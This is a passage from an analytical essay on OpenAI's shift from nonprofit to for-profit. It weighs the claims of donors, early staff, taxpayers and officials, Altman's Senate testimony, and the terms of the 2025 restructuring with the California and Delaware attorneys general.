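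OpenAI's staff would find that test especially hard to meet because OpenAI's declared beneficiary is all of humanity. The wider a charity's purpose, the fewer people have an interest in it that differs from everyone else's. In *He Depu v. Yahoo! Inc* (2020), a federal appeals court let imprisoned Chinese dissidents sue over a trust that Yahoo had allegedly set up to help people like them. An OpenAI researcher is not in a comparable position, but might be if a donor had given money specifically to pay or train safety researchers and OpenAI had spent it on something else, since that would resemble the Alabama case.

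Long service to a cause does not make someone its settlor either. In the Narcotics Anonymous case that Gonzalez Rogers cited in Musk's favour, *Ruling on Appeal* (2022), a regional group of members claimed the right to enforce the fellowship's trust. The group lost because the settlor was the fellowship as a whole, acting through delegates. The group also could not rely on a special interest, because the trust was revocable. Revocability might not be an obstacle in OpenAI's case, since its certificate irrevocably dedicated its property to its purposes, but the ruling is still discouraging for early employees who feel they built the organisation.

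None of these decisions depended on how far below the market rate anyone had agreed to work. Arguably that should change, because courts let a donor of $100,000 enforce her conditions but ignore a researcher who gave up $600,000. But a donor can write down what her money is for, and a court can trace how it was spent. A researcher's work mixes with everyone else's, and if each underpaid employee could sue over the mission, a charity might face hundreds of incompatible accounts of what it had promised. Mead and Pollack reject the usual fear of a flood of lawsuits for lack of evidence, but they still conclude that employees need less help from the courts than a charity's beneficiaries do, partly because employees can complain internally or leave. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when their threat to resign brought Altman back within days, and no donor has had that kind of power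 over OpenAI since Musk left.

### A researcher who took less and ended up with more

This case and its figures are invented. Maya joins a nonprofit AI lab in San Francisco at the start of 2017. A large technology company has offered her $500,000 a year, and the lab pays $300,000. She asks the research director whether the lab will stay a nonprofit, and he sincerely promises that it will. In 2019 the lab creates a for-profit arm and gives her a stake in it. She leaves at the end of that year and sells her stake for $3 million at the end of 2025.

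She gave up $200,000 a year for three years, or $600,000 before tax. At a 5 percent annual return, the extra pay would have grown to about $845,000 by the end of 2025. Her stake therefore left her roughly $2.2 million better off than the other job would have.

A reliance claim compares what happened to Maya with what would have happened if she had not believed the director. She would have worked at the other company and would not have received the stake, so all her equity counts toward repaying her for 2017 and 2018. Maya might object that the stake rewarded only her work in 2019, since a colleague who joined that January at full market pay may have received just as much. That could be a fair complaint about how the lab shared its gains, but it does not change the comparison for her reliance claim.

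So she has no financial loss and probably no legal claim. A fraud claim would fail anyway because the director was sincere. Promissory estoppel requires a loss, and a court would see little injustice in leaving her with her $3 million. If her stake had sold for $300,000, she would still be about $545,000 short and might have a claim worth bringing.

Whether the money also ends Maya's moral claim depends on why the promise was binding. On Thomson's view, a broken promise wrongs only someone it leaves worse off, so Maya has no complaint unless she lost something besides money. On the views of Scanlon, Owens and Shiffrin, the lab has compensated her for her loss but has still wronged her by breaking its word. They seem right in this case, because Maya's $3 million came from the very change that the director had promised would not happen. If that payment ended her claim, a lab could break any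 promise to its staff without asking them, as long as it made enough money by doing so to give them a share.

### Having one's work serve another end

An employee can be compensated and still have a complaint about what her work was used for. Suppose a pacifist writes navigation software for ambulances after her employer promises never to sell it to an army. The company then sells it to a missile manufacturer and gives her a generous share of the price. The money does not resolve her complaint and may make it worse, because she now profits from a sale she would have refused to help with.

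Markov made this kind of complaint in his declaration for the former OpenAI employees, telling the court that OpenAI had used its charter and mission "as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public", Goldman reported, although much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. In a 2018 email quoted in *Musk v. Altman*, Kevin Scott of Microsoft described what OpenAI's donors had funded as an open effort to "concentrate" machine learning talent. Some of the researchers this brought together had joined because the effort was supposed to be open.

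An employee has grounds to complain about a change in her employer's mission only if the employer assured her about the purpose of the work and she would have refused the job without that assurance. Most employees don't meet these conditions. Someone who designs kitchen appliances, for example, does not usually choose the job for its purpose, and she has not relied on anything the company told her about it.

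That second requirement is a problem for Maya because her alternative was a large technology company, so she evidently had no objection to working for profit. If she would only have asked a commercial lab for more pay, then she lost only money, and her equity has made up for it. She has a further complaint only if she objected to this particular use of her work. For example, she might have thought that improving a search engine was harmless but that a company racing to build AGI for its investors was dangerous. Many of OpenAI's early recruits had worked at Google or Facebook or had offers from them, so they would have to explain their objection in the same way.

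OpenAI could reply that its staff were free to leave, which is a good answer for work they did after they knew about the change. Maya stayed for about nine months after the for-profit arm appeared, and cannot say the lab tricked her into working those months. But leaving would not have recovered the work she did in 2017 and 2018. OpenAI moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company, presumably including the work of people who had already left. For anyone with vested equity, the exit agreements also made it costly to leave and speak openly about why.

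Accepting equity looks more like consent. Someone who takes a stake in a for-profit company, understands what it is and keeps it for years has probably accepted that the company exists, but not necessarily whatever it later becomes. The employees who joined OpenAI LP signed documents stating that the Charter came before their returns, so their equity came with a new assurance about the mission. An employee who signed in 2019 agreed to capped returns under the nonprofit's control, which is poor evidence that she would have agreed to remove the caps.

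No sensible recruit expects a young lab to follow its first plan forever. If a recruiter only described the current plan, the lab's duty was to be honest about its doubts and to warn staff when it changed course. Most of OpenAI's recruits probably heard only a description of this kind. Their best complaint is that the founders sometimes kept their doubts to themselves, as Sutskever did when he privately expected OpenAI to become less open. Maya, however, asked for a promise and got one. The director gave her his word so that she would not have to worry about a change of plan.

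### Before and after March 2019

People who joined OpenAI before March 2019 have a stronger complaint about profit than those who joined later, because they joined a charity. Among them, those who took low pay and left before OpenAI could offer equity have the best claim to compensation, at least morally. Those who stayed and became rich can complain only about how OpenAI used their work.

An employee who joined later knew that OpenAI had investors, so she cannot complain that it became a business. She probably also received equity, which would make a financial loss hard to show. She has to rely on OpenAI's assurances that the nonprofit was in control, and argue that she helped to build something powerful because she believed a charity could restrain it. The strength of that complaint depends on how much of its control the nonprofit has kept.

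## What governments gave OpenAI on the strength of its mission

Donors gave OpenAI money, and some of its early staff accepted less pay than they could have earned elsewhere. Governments gave it a tax exemption. Officials may also have trusted what its leaders told them when they might otherwise have investigated, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### What OpenAI told the tax authority

OpenAI applied to the Internal Revenue Service for charitable status on 1 September 2016, according to the registration form it filed in California (OpenAI, 2017). The IRS approved the application nine weeks later.

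OpenAI gave a copy of its application to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In the application, OpenAI wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations, and intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Its research plans, modest by later standards, were to train an AI agent to play many different games, build a robot that could do housework, and develop technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language.

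In its application to the tax authority, OpenAI said it would regularly publish its results and share its software under open source licences, and it called regular sharing "central to the mission". This was a firmer commitment to openness than the hedged one in its certificate of incorporation. By July 2019 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a commercial agreement with Microsoft, and it moved almost all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into that arm.

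Most of the other statements described what OpenAI planned at the time. They were false only if its founders already planned something else, and the evidence for that is weak. The founders had discussed a for-profit company before they chose a nonprofit, but Brockman's private notes about wanting a for-profit date from November 2017, 14 months after the application. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer at the firm Venable, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical. He said OpenAI's later structure did not appear to be what it planned in 2016, which was fine "because that may have developed later".

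Steinberg's view seems legally correct. To keep its exemption, a charity must operate for its charitable purpose. It may not pass its earnings to insiders such as directors, or serve anyone's private interests more than incidentally. It may own a business and change its plans, but it must report significant changes on its annual tax return, which Steinberg said OpenAI had done. However, under Treasury regulations, a charity can rely on the approval only as long as there is no substantial change in its character, purposes or methods of operation.

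OpenAI's leaders saw that these rules could become a problem. When Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, one aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", according to the ruling on FindLaw. The more a company run by a charity enriches its investors, the more likely the tax authority is to question whether the charity is working for them. A charity that only owns shares in a company faces less of this risk, because the tax authority does not usually treat the company's business as the charity's own. So a rule meant to keep charities working for the public gave OpenAI a reason to end the nonprofit control it had presented to the public as a safeguard.

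### What the exemption cost taxpayers

OpenAI's own tax exemption probably saved it little at first, because gifts to a charity are not taxable income and it had few other earnings. The deduction for its donors was worth more. In 2016 and 2017 the top rate of federal income tax was 39.6 percent, so a donor who paid that rate and deducted a $100 gift cut her tax bill by $39.60. Other taxpayers in effect paid that part of the gift.

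At that rate, deducting $38 million would have saved Musk about $15 million. He gave roughly $10 million of it from 2018 onwards, when the top rate was 37 percent, which lowers the saving to about $14.8 million.

That is an illustrative maximum for the federal income tax he could have saved by giving cash, and he may have saved much less. In 2016 and 2017, a donor could deduct cash gifts to a public charity only up to half of his income each year, though he could carry any excess forward for five years. A deduction also saves nothing for someone who owes no tax. But if Musk had put shares that had risen in value into his donor-advised funds, he could also have avoided capital gains tax on them.

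If every donor had deducted their gifts at the top rate of 39.6 percent, the $133.2 million in donations would have reduced tax revenue by about $53 million. The actual figure is probably lower, since not every donor would have paid the top rate. Even $53 million is tiny compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2023. But the donations came when OpenAI had nothing to sell, and taxpayers received no shares in return, only the charity's commitment to use its property for a public purpose.

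William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Musk about the deductions in cross-examination at the trial, according to Courthouse News and to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. Musk protested that Savitt's questions were "designed to trick me". The subject was fair, though, because if Musk did save $15 million in tax, his gifts cost him only $23 million, and other taxpayers bore part of the loss he complained about.

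### The judge's remark about the public's money

Musk's lawyers cited the tax subsidy in February 2025, when they asked Gonzalez Rogers to halt the restructuring. They said OpenAI had an unfair advantage over its competitors because it had developed its technology with tax-subsidized money and then moved the technology into for-profit companies. She asked whether their point was really that people should not be able to deduct gifts to a nonprofit that then puts the money to for-profit use, and they agreed that it was.

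The judge accepted that argument in the March 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She wrote that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs "when the public's money is used to fund" a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. Local News Matters called this a curveball because the same order denied the injunction Musk wanted.

The judge's remark carries less legal weight than it appears to, because irreparable harm is only one part of the test for an injunction, and she did not find that OpenAI had used public money to pay for a conversion.

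A charity does not have to refund the Treasury when it sells its technology, because the proceeds still belong to the charity. If it gets a fair price, the public's contribution still serves a public purpose. The public loses if the charity accepts too little or gives up something money cannot replace, such as control over a dangerous technology. The harm to taxpayers therefore depends on what OpenAI's nonprofit received and what it kept.

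### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called OpenAI "an unusual company". "We are governed by a nonprofit," he said, adding that its mission and Charter drove its activities. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana later asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI".

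Altman's statement to the senators about nonprofit control was true, but it omitted that fifteen months earlier he had shared plans with Microsoft to remove the nonprofit from control. He did not have to list every plan OpenAI had considered, and OpenAI may have set this one aside by then. If he still hoped to carry it out, he was offering the senators a reassurance that he expected to withdraw. In its open letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had not adequately explained why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 became obstacles in 2024.

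His answer about equity caused him more trouble. At the trial in May 2026, Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged him for not telling the Senate about it, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination, according to Tech Brew.

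Altman's answer was accurate if "equity" means shares that he held directly. It was still misleading, because Kennedy was asking about money, and an indirect interest can make money too. Kennedy's only follow-up on the point was "Really?" Altman's answer was probably not perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury, because the questioner can ask a more precise question.

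### Whether officials went easier on OpenAI

There is little evidence that OpenAI's structure persuaded any official to regulate it more lightly. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Cory Booker came closest to showing an interest in the structure. He called Altman "a bit of a unicorn", asked "why nonprofit?", and noted that OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. Altman began to explain that the founders had wanted to build the technology with humanity's interests at heart, but Booker was short of time and cut him off. Booker did not treat the structure as a reason to worry less. He went on to say that he was worried about a few companies gaining too much power, and mentioned Microsoft's backing of OpenAI as an example.

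No senator at the hearing appears to have argued that a nonprofit needed fewer rules, and Altman did not ask for fewer. He proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models, safety tests that models must pass before release, and independent audits. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, not on start-ups.

This made a strong impression on the senators. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said he had spoken to Altman privately and agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the risks. The senators seem to have trusted Altman's manner and his willingness to accept rules more than OpenAI's corporate form.

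The senators also heard a warning from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman. He told them that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He quoted OpenAI's original aim of working free from any need for financial return, and said that seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. "Missions drift," he said. A senator who heard that would have been careless to rely on OpenAI's mission alone.

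Two years later, Altman was less enthusiastic about regulation. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that badly designed rules should not slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported. He had not promised in 2023 to support licensing forever, so he wronged nobody by changing his position. He still presented OpenAI as different from its competitors, writing in his prepared statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), that it "is not a normal company and never will be".

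At the same hearing, Altman gave a misleading account of the restructuring. OpenAI had announced three days earlier that the nonprofit would keep control, and Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked what had gone into the decision. According to her office, Altman replied that "we never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything". This is defensible in a narrow sense, since the nonprofit would have continued to exist under the earlier plan, but it would have lost control of the business. OpenAI had worked on that plan for months before dropping it, according to *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025).

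### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced that OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models before release with help from outside experts, protect the models from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments carried no penalties of their own, so the government was trusting the companies to keep them.

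That trust did not depend on OpenAI's being a charity, since Google and Meta had ordinary shareholders and made the same commitments. None of the seven companies promised to keep a particular corporate structure. If OpenAI later released a model without the tests it had agreed to, the government could complain whether or not a nonprofit still controlled the company.

The comparison with Google and Meta also makes it hard to argue that Congress held back from regulating OpenAI because of its mission. Congress did not pass the kind of licensing law that Altman had suggested, even for companies that had never claimed to be charities.

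### Charity regulators before 2024

The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. Neither is known to have objected publicly before 2024 to the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology to a for-profit company.

Officials may have held back because they trusted OpenAI's mission, but there are other plausible explanations. A charity is allowed to own a business, and the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's. According to ABC News, nonprofit experts generally agreed in 2024 that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to comply with the rules. Attorneys general are also short of staff and may not look closely at a charity until somebody complains. Without records of what officials thought at the time, their inaction is not evidence that they relied on anything OpenAI said.

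If California and Delaware did rely on OpenAI's mission, they lost little legal power by waiting. Section 12596 of the California Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, while Musk had only three. Both states' attorneys general could still intervene when OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control in December 2024, and they reached agreements with the company in October 2025.

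Governments probably lost bargaining power. In early 2019, a regulator could have asked for changes before Microsoft had invested anything. By the end of 2024, employees and investors had billions of dollars in the for-profit business, which made the business much harder to undo.

### Why a government seldom needs a reliance claim

If a charity breaks its word to a donor, she can complain, stop giving or go to court. A government can do more. It can pass a law that applies to every lab, whatever each one promised, take away a tax exemption, tax insiders who received too much from a charity, or order a company to hand over documents. It can also prosecute people who lie to it in documents such as OpenAI's (2025) tax return for 2024, which Altman signed under penalties of perjury.

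These powers also weaken a government's complaint that OpenAI misled it by changing its structure. Someone who relies on an assurance has a good claim only if the reliance was reasonable. Ellen, the invented donor, could do no more to keep the lab a nonprofit than get its director's word. Congress could have asked OpenAI for a binding commitment, or made nonprofit control a condition of some legal privilege. A government that chose not to require something has less reason to feel wronged when a company stops doing it.

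This argument works better for a lab's promises than for its factual claims, because officials can protect themselves against a change of plan more easily than against a false answer. They can write whatever rules they like, but they often depend on a lab to tell them what its models can do and who profits from them. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the witnesses that if Congress set up new agencies without enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

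A government therefore has a stronger complaint when a lab misinforms it than when a lab disappoints it. Altman's statement about his equity deserves more criticism than his statement that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, because it gave senators an incomplete picture of his interests when they were deciding how far to believe him. Although OpenAI later tried to end the nonprofit's control, his description of that structure was accurate, and the senators had the power to make it compulsory.

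### Whether citizens have a complaint of their own

Citizens paid for part of OpenAI's early work through the tax system, and their representatives questioned its leaders, but this gives citizens almost no legal grounds to sue. Federal courts generally refuse to hear cases from people whose only injury is that they pay taxes. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), the Supreme Court also turned away low-income patients who objected that the IRS was treating hospitals as charities even if they gave little free care. Hospitals had harmed the patients by refusing to treat them, but the patients could not show that the IRS's policy had caused the refusals.

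State charity law is no more helpful. In the January 2026 ruling, available on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that when California's Supreme Court allowed more people to sue over charitable trusts, it still wanted to protect charities from lawsuits by the general public. That seems sensible, given how little each person has at stake. Americans file around 150 million individual tax returns a year, so a $15 million subsidy comes to about ten cents a return.

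The moral case is better, because officials act for other people. Suppose Ellen sends her accountant to ask the lab whether it will remain a nonprofit, and the director promises him that it will. If the lab breaks that promise, Ellen can complain even though she never spoke to the director, because he knew the accountant was asking for her. Altman likewise knew, when he answered a senator's question, that the senator was asking on behalf of the public. If he misled the Senate about his interests, he misled the people it represents, and they can object whether or not any senator does.

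But an agent who can accept an assurance for someone can usually release the speaker from it too. If Ellen's accountant had authority to agree to a change and did so, her complaint would be mainly against him. Citizens are in a similar position when an attorney general approves a charity's new structure. They can say he made a poor bargain and vote against him, but it is harder for them to say the charity ignored them, unless it got his approval by hiding something important.

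This argument also does not cover everyone OpenAI said it would serve. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but people outside the United States did not elect the senators who questioned Altman or the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI. Nobody with authority to speak for those people has agreed to any change, though by the same reasoning, nobody with that authority received a promise on their behalf.

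## Whether the 2025 restructuring kept what people had relied on

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general has legal authority to represent a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for written commitments. How much of what donors and staff relied on survives depends largely on those commitments.

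### The terms of October 2025

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's at about $135 billion. Both figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion.

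The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26 percent stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, although the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) does not describe that power as the Foundation's alone. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its material assets. The company must also lend the Foundation staff, models and research free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation needs.

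The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require changes or halt a release, even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

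On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states and called this one the most important.

The restructuring ended the caps on investors' profits, and all shareholders now own ordinary stock. In partial compensation, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. The warrant pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI describes the amount of extra equity only as "significant".

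Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel verifies. OpenAI had told the public that its nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI.

### What was left of each commitment

| | What OpenAI had promised | What remained | What went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AGI that benefits all of humanity, with the mission ahead of investors' returns | The same mission for the Foundation and the company, with absolute priority on safety and security | Absolute priority on everything else |
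| Structure | A nonprofit in control, with capped returns and any excess for the nonprofit | The Foundation appoints the directors, and its committee can halt a release | The caps, the claim to the excess, and the board's say over when OpenAI has reached AGI |
| Openness | To "seek to" open source its technology, and from 2020 to "seek to distribute" it | The 2020 wording, and a new duty to report publicly on the mission each year | Little in 2025, because OpenAI had dropped the open source clause five years earlier |

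The restructuring kept the wording of OpenAI's mission but reduced its legal priority. Under the earlier operating agreement, the mission came before profit in every decision. Now it must come first only on safety and security issues. If the company had to choose between offering a tutoring service almost free in poor countries and using the same computers for a profitable service for banks, its directors may now weigh shareholders' returns against the mission, because the choice is not obviously a safety question. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", so the directors will often have to decide for themselves whether something like advertising to teenagers falls under the strict rule or the looser one.

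Whether the nonprofit lost money when the caps ended depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors had taken out more than $250 billion, and everything after that. It now has a share of every dollar. The figures below assume that the caps came to exactly $250 billion and that the nonprofit keeps its 26 percent stake, and they exclude the warrant.

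| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part now |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The middle column makes the old arrangement look better than it was, because some of the caps were rising. After ten annual increases, the cap on Microsoft's returns from its 2023 investment alone would have passed $370 billion. Profits that arrived slowly might never have reached the nonprofit.

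Even so, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim to the profits if AGI makes a few investors extremely rich, which is the outcome OpenAI had designed the caps for. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, called the result a "relative win on governance" compared with the earlier plan but an "enormous loss on the profit caps". That seems right for anyone who joined after 2019 because of the caps. But a donor from 2016 gave before the caps existed, and might reasonably prefer a charity with $130 billion now to one with a remote chance of trillions.

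The negotiated terms hardly address openness. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish research or code, and neither attorney general secured anything for a researcher who joined in 2016 because the lab shared its science. When the company shares research with the Foundation, the arrangements must preserve the value of the intellectual property, which if anything favours secrecy. OpenAI does release some work, including two models in August 2025 whose weights anyone can download, and the Foundation plans to fund open health datasets.

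### Whether the nonprofit was only a means

OpenAI's main defence is that it promised a mission and chose a structure to serve it. Taylor wrote that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit dedicated to that same mission". The early documents support this defence. The founders never promised to keep the 2015 structure, and in 2019 OpenAI warned that it might update its arrangements. A charity that refused ever to change its original corporate form could undermine its purpose.

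The twelve former employees who tried to file a brief in Musk's case took the opposite view. They had trusted the mission because a nonprofit controlled the company, and they thought its promises would stop being credible without that control. One of them, Steven Adler, told CalMatters in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the safety committee needed more independence under the final deal. He hoped a truly independent body would protect the mission better than one that "feels any pull toward profits".

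The vagueness of the mission strengthens their argument. Nobody can easily check whether a company is benefiting all of humanity, and a company under pressure to make money can usually persuade itself that it is. A recruit who doubted the promise could check who appointed the directors and what happened to the profits, and those facts gave her a reason to believe it. OpenAI's leaders understood this, since they told recruits and senators that the structure was a reason to trust the company.

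But the argument does not show that OpenAI had to keep the same structure forever. MacCormick's swimmer, Jones, is relying on Macdonald to get him up the cliff. Macdonald may switch from the rope to a ladder, provided he makes sure the ladder will hold before he lets go of the rope. OpenAI could likewise replace one safeguard with another that did the same job, but it could not fairly remove a safeguard without replacing it just because its mission was unchanged.

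By that standard, OpenAI's first plan, proposed in December 2024, failed because it would have left the company outside the nonprofit's control with no comparable restraint. The final deal is much harder to judge. The campaign Not For Private Gain called it "still inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

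### A rich charity and a controlling one

By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. OpenAI has committed the Foundation to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. That commitment alone is nearly 190 times the total donors gave between 2016 and 2020. If the donors had wanted only for their money to do good on a large scale, this would be an exceptional result for a charitable gift.

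However, a charity can have wealth without control, and OpenAI's critics disagree about which matters more. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI hand over its charitable assets to independent charities. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, valued those assets at more than $300 billion in the foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

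Money was a reasonable substitute in that case, because the new foundations could pay for health care that the insurer no longer provided as a charity. It is a poorer substitute for control over AGI, because no grant can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain therefore focused more on who would run the company. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the litigator Tyler Whitmer called the end of the nonprofit's exclusive control a "poignant loss" for the public, though he also credited the attorneys general with winning major concessions.

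The two aims can also conflict. Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth. If the safety committee halted a release and the share price fell 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion. Its directors have a legal duty to accept that loss if the mission requires it. But the previous nonprofit had less to lose from an ordinary setback, because it would have received nothing until OpenAI had made its investors very rich.

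*OpenAI Report Card*, a review critics published a year after the deal, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The directors of each board are supposed to keep their duties separate and must take annual training in how to do so, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that the arrangement had "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

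Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more open to the deal. He told CalMatters that the safety committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under it, but that much would depend on the committee's members and their relationship to the company.

The committee's membership has improved somewhat. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, he joined the safety committee while saying publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Choosing such an open critic suggests that OpenAI did not want a compliant committee.

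His appointment also met a deadline. Both states had given the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, Kolter and one other, who served only on its board. *OpenAI Report Card* fairly called the appointment the bare minimum, but its suggestion that this was a publicity move is a guess. California's wording refers to a "current" director, which suggests that someone already on both boards would step down from one. OpenAI instead brought in a new person, which satisfies Delaware's wording and probably the purpose of both agreements, but everyone who was already on both boards stayed on both.

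Some of the report card's other charges are overstated. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring, but the change it cites was to the mission summary on a tax return. The memorandum left the mission in the certificate of incorporation unchanged. The report card also treats proper staffing of the safety committee as a requirement of the memorandum. The memorandum has no such term, although the Foundation's right to borrow the company's staff could serve the same purpose.

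It makes a stronger case about the directors' other interests. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate. A conflict like this does not prove that anyone acted improperly, since directors can disclose an interest and abstain. But it gives a recruit less reason to feel assured by the Foundation's control, because she would have to trust people whose finances she could not see.

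Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. Weissman overlooks the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023. But a staff revolt forced the board to reinstate him within days. This suggests that the right to choose a company's directors gives little control if its employees can threaten to leave together, a problem that no term in the 2025 agreements fixes.

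### Whether OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI also argues that it had no real choice. Training the most capable models costs far more than donors have ever offered an AI lab, and OpenAI competes for researchers with companies that pay them in stock. Bartlett agreed that being a nonprofit had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and give its employees equity.

The figures partly support this. Donors gave OpenAI $133.2 million in its first five years. In October 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank reportedly approved a single $22.5 billion investment, about 170 times as much, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). SoftBank made its approval conditional on the restructuring. No charity has raised that much in gifts for scientific research.

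This is a good defence of the for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019. It is a less convincing defence of the 2025 restructuring, because by then OpenAI had raised $13 billion from Microsoft under nonprofit control and with capped returns. The old structure could attract a lot of capital, though not an unlimited amount.

The history of the first plan also counts against the defence. Investors had reportedly disliked the nonprofit's control since the board fired Altman, and OpenAI proposed to end it. After the attorneys general objected, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. SoftBank still approved the money, so ending nonprofit control was evidently not necessary. Ending the caps might have been, but SoftBank's preference for uncapped stock does not show that every investor would have refused a higher cap.

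OpenAI had also created part of the pressure by agreeing in late 2024 that $6.6 billion of new investment would become debt unless it restructured. That gave it a strong reason to restructure, but a new promise doesn't cancel an earlier one that conflicts with it. If OpenAI owed its early supporters any assurance about its structure, it should have considered that before agreeing to the investment terms.

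The argument about money depends on the assumption that OpenAI has to be among the leading labs. Its Charter supports this, stating that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. A small nonprofit that published excellent papers might have had little influence over what Google built. But the Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival shows that the mission never required OpenAI to win regardless of the consequences, and a smaller lab could have pursued it in another way.

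On Scanlon's account, an emergency can excuse a broken promise. OpenAI might have a case if the alternative to restructuring in 2025 had been to close. The evidence shows that the alternative was closer to falling behind. That is serious, but a donor or recruit could reasonably have expected OpenAI to accept it for a while, or at least to consult them about it.

### What a promise to a regulator adds

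The 2025 agreements are much more precise than the founding mission, and they are enforceable. The memorandum is between OpenAI and California's attorney general, acting for the people of the state. It has no expiry date, and any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

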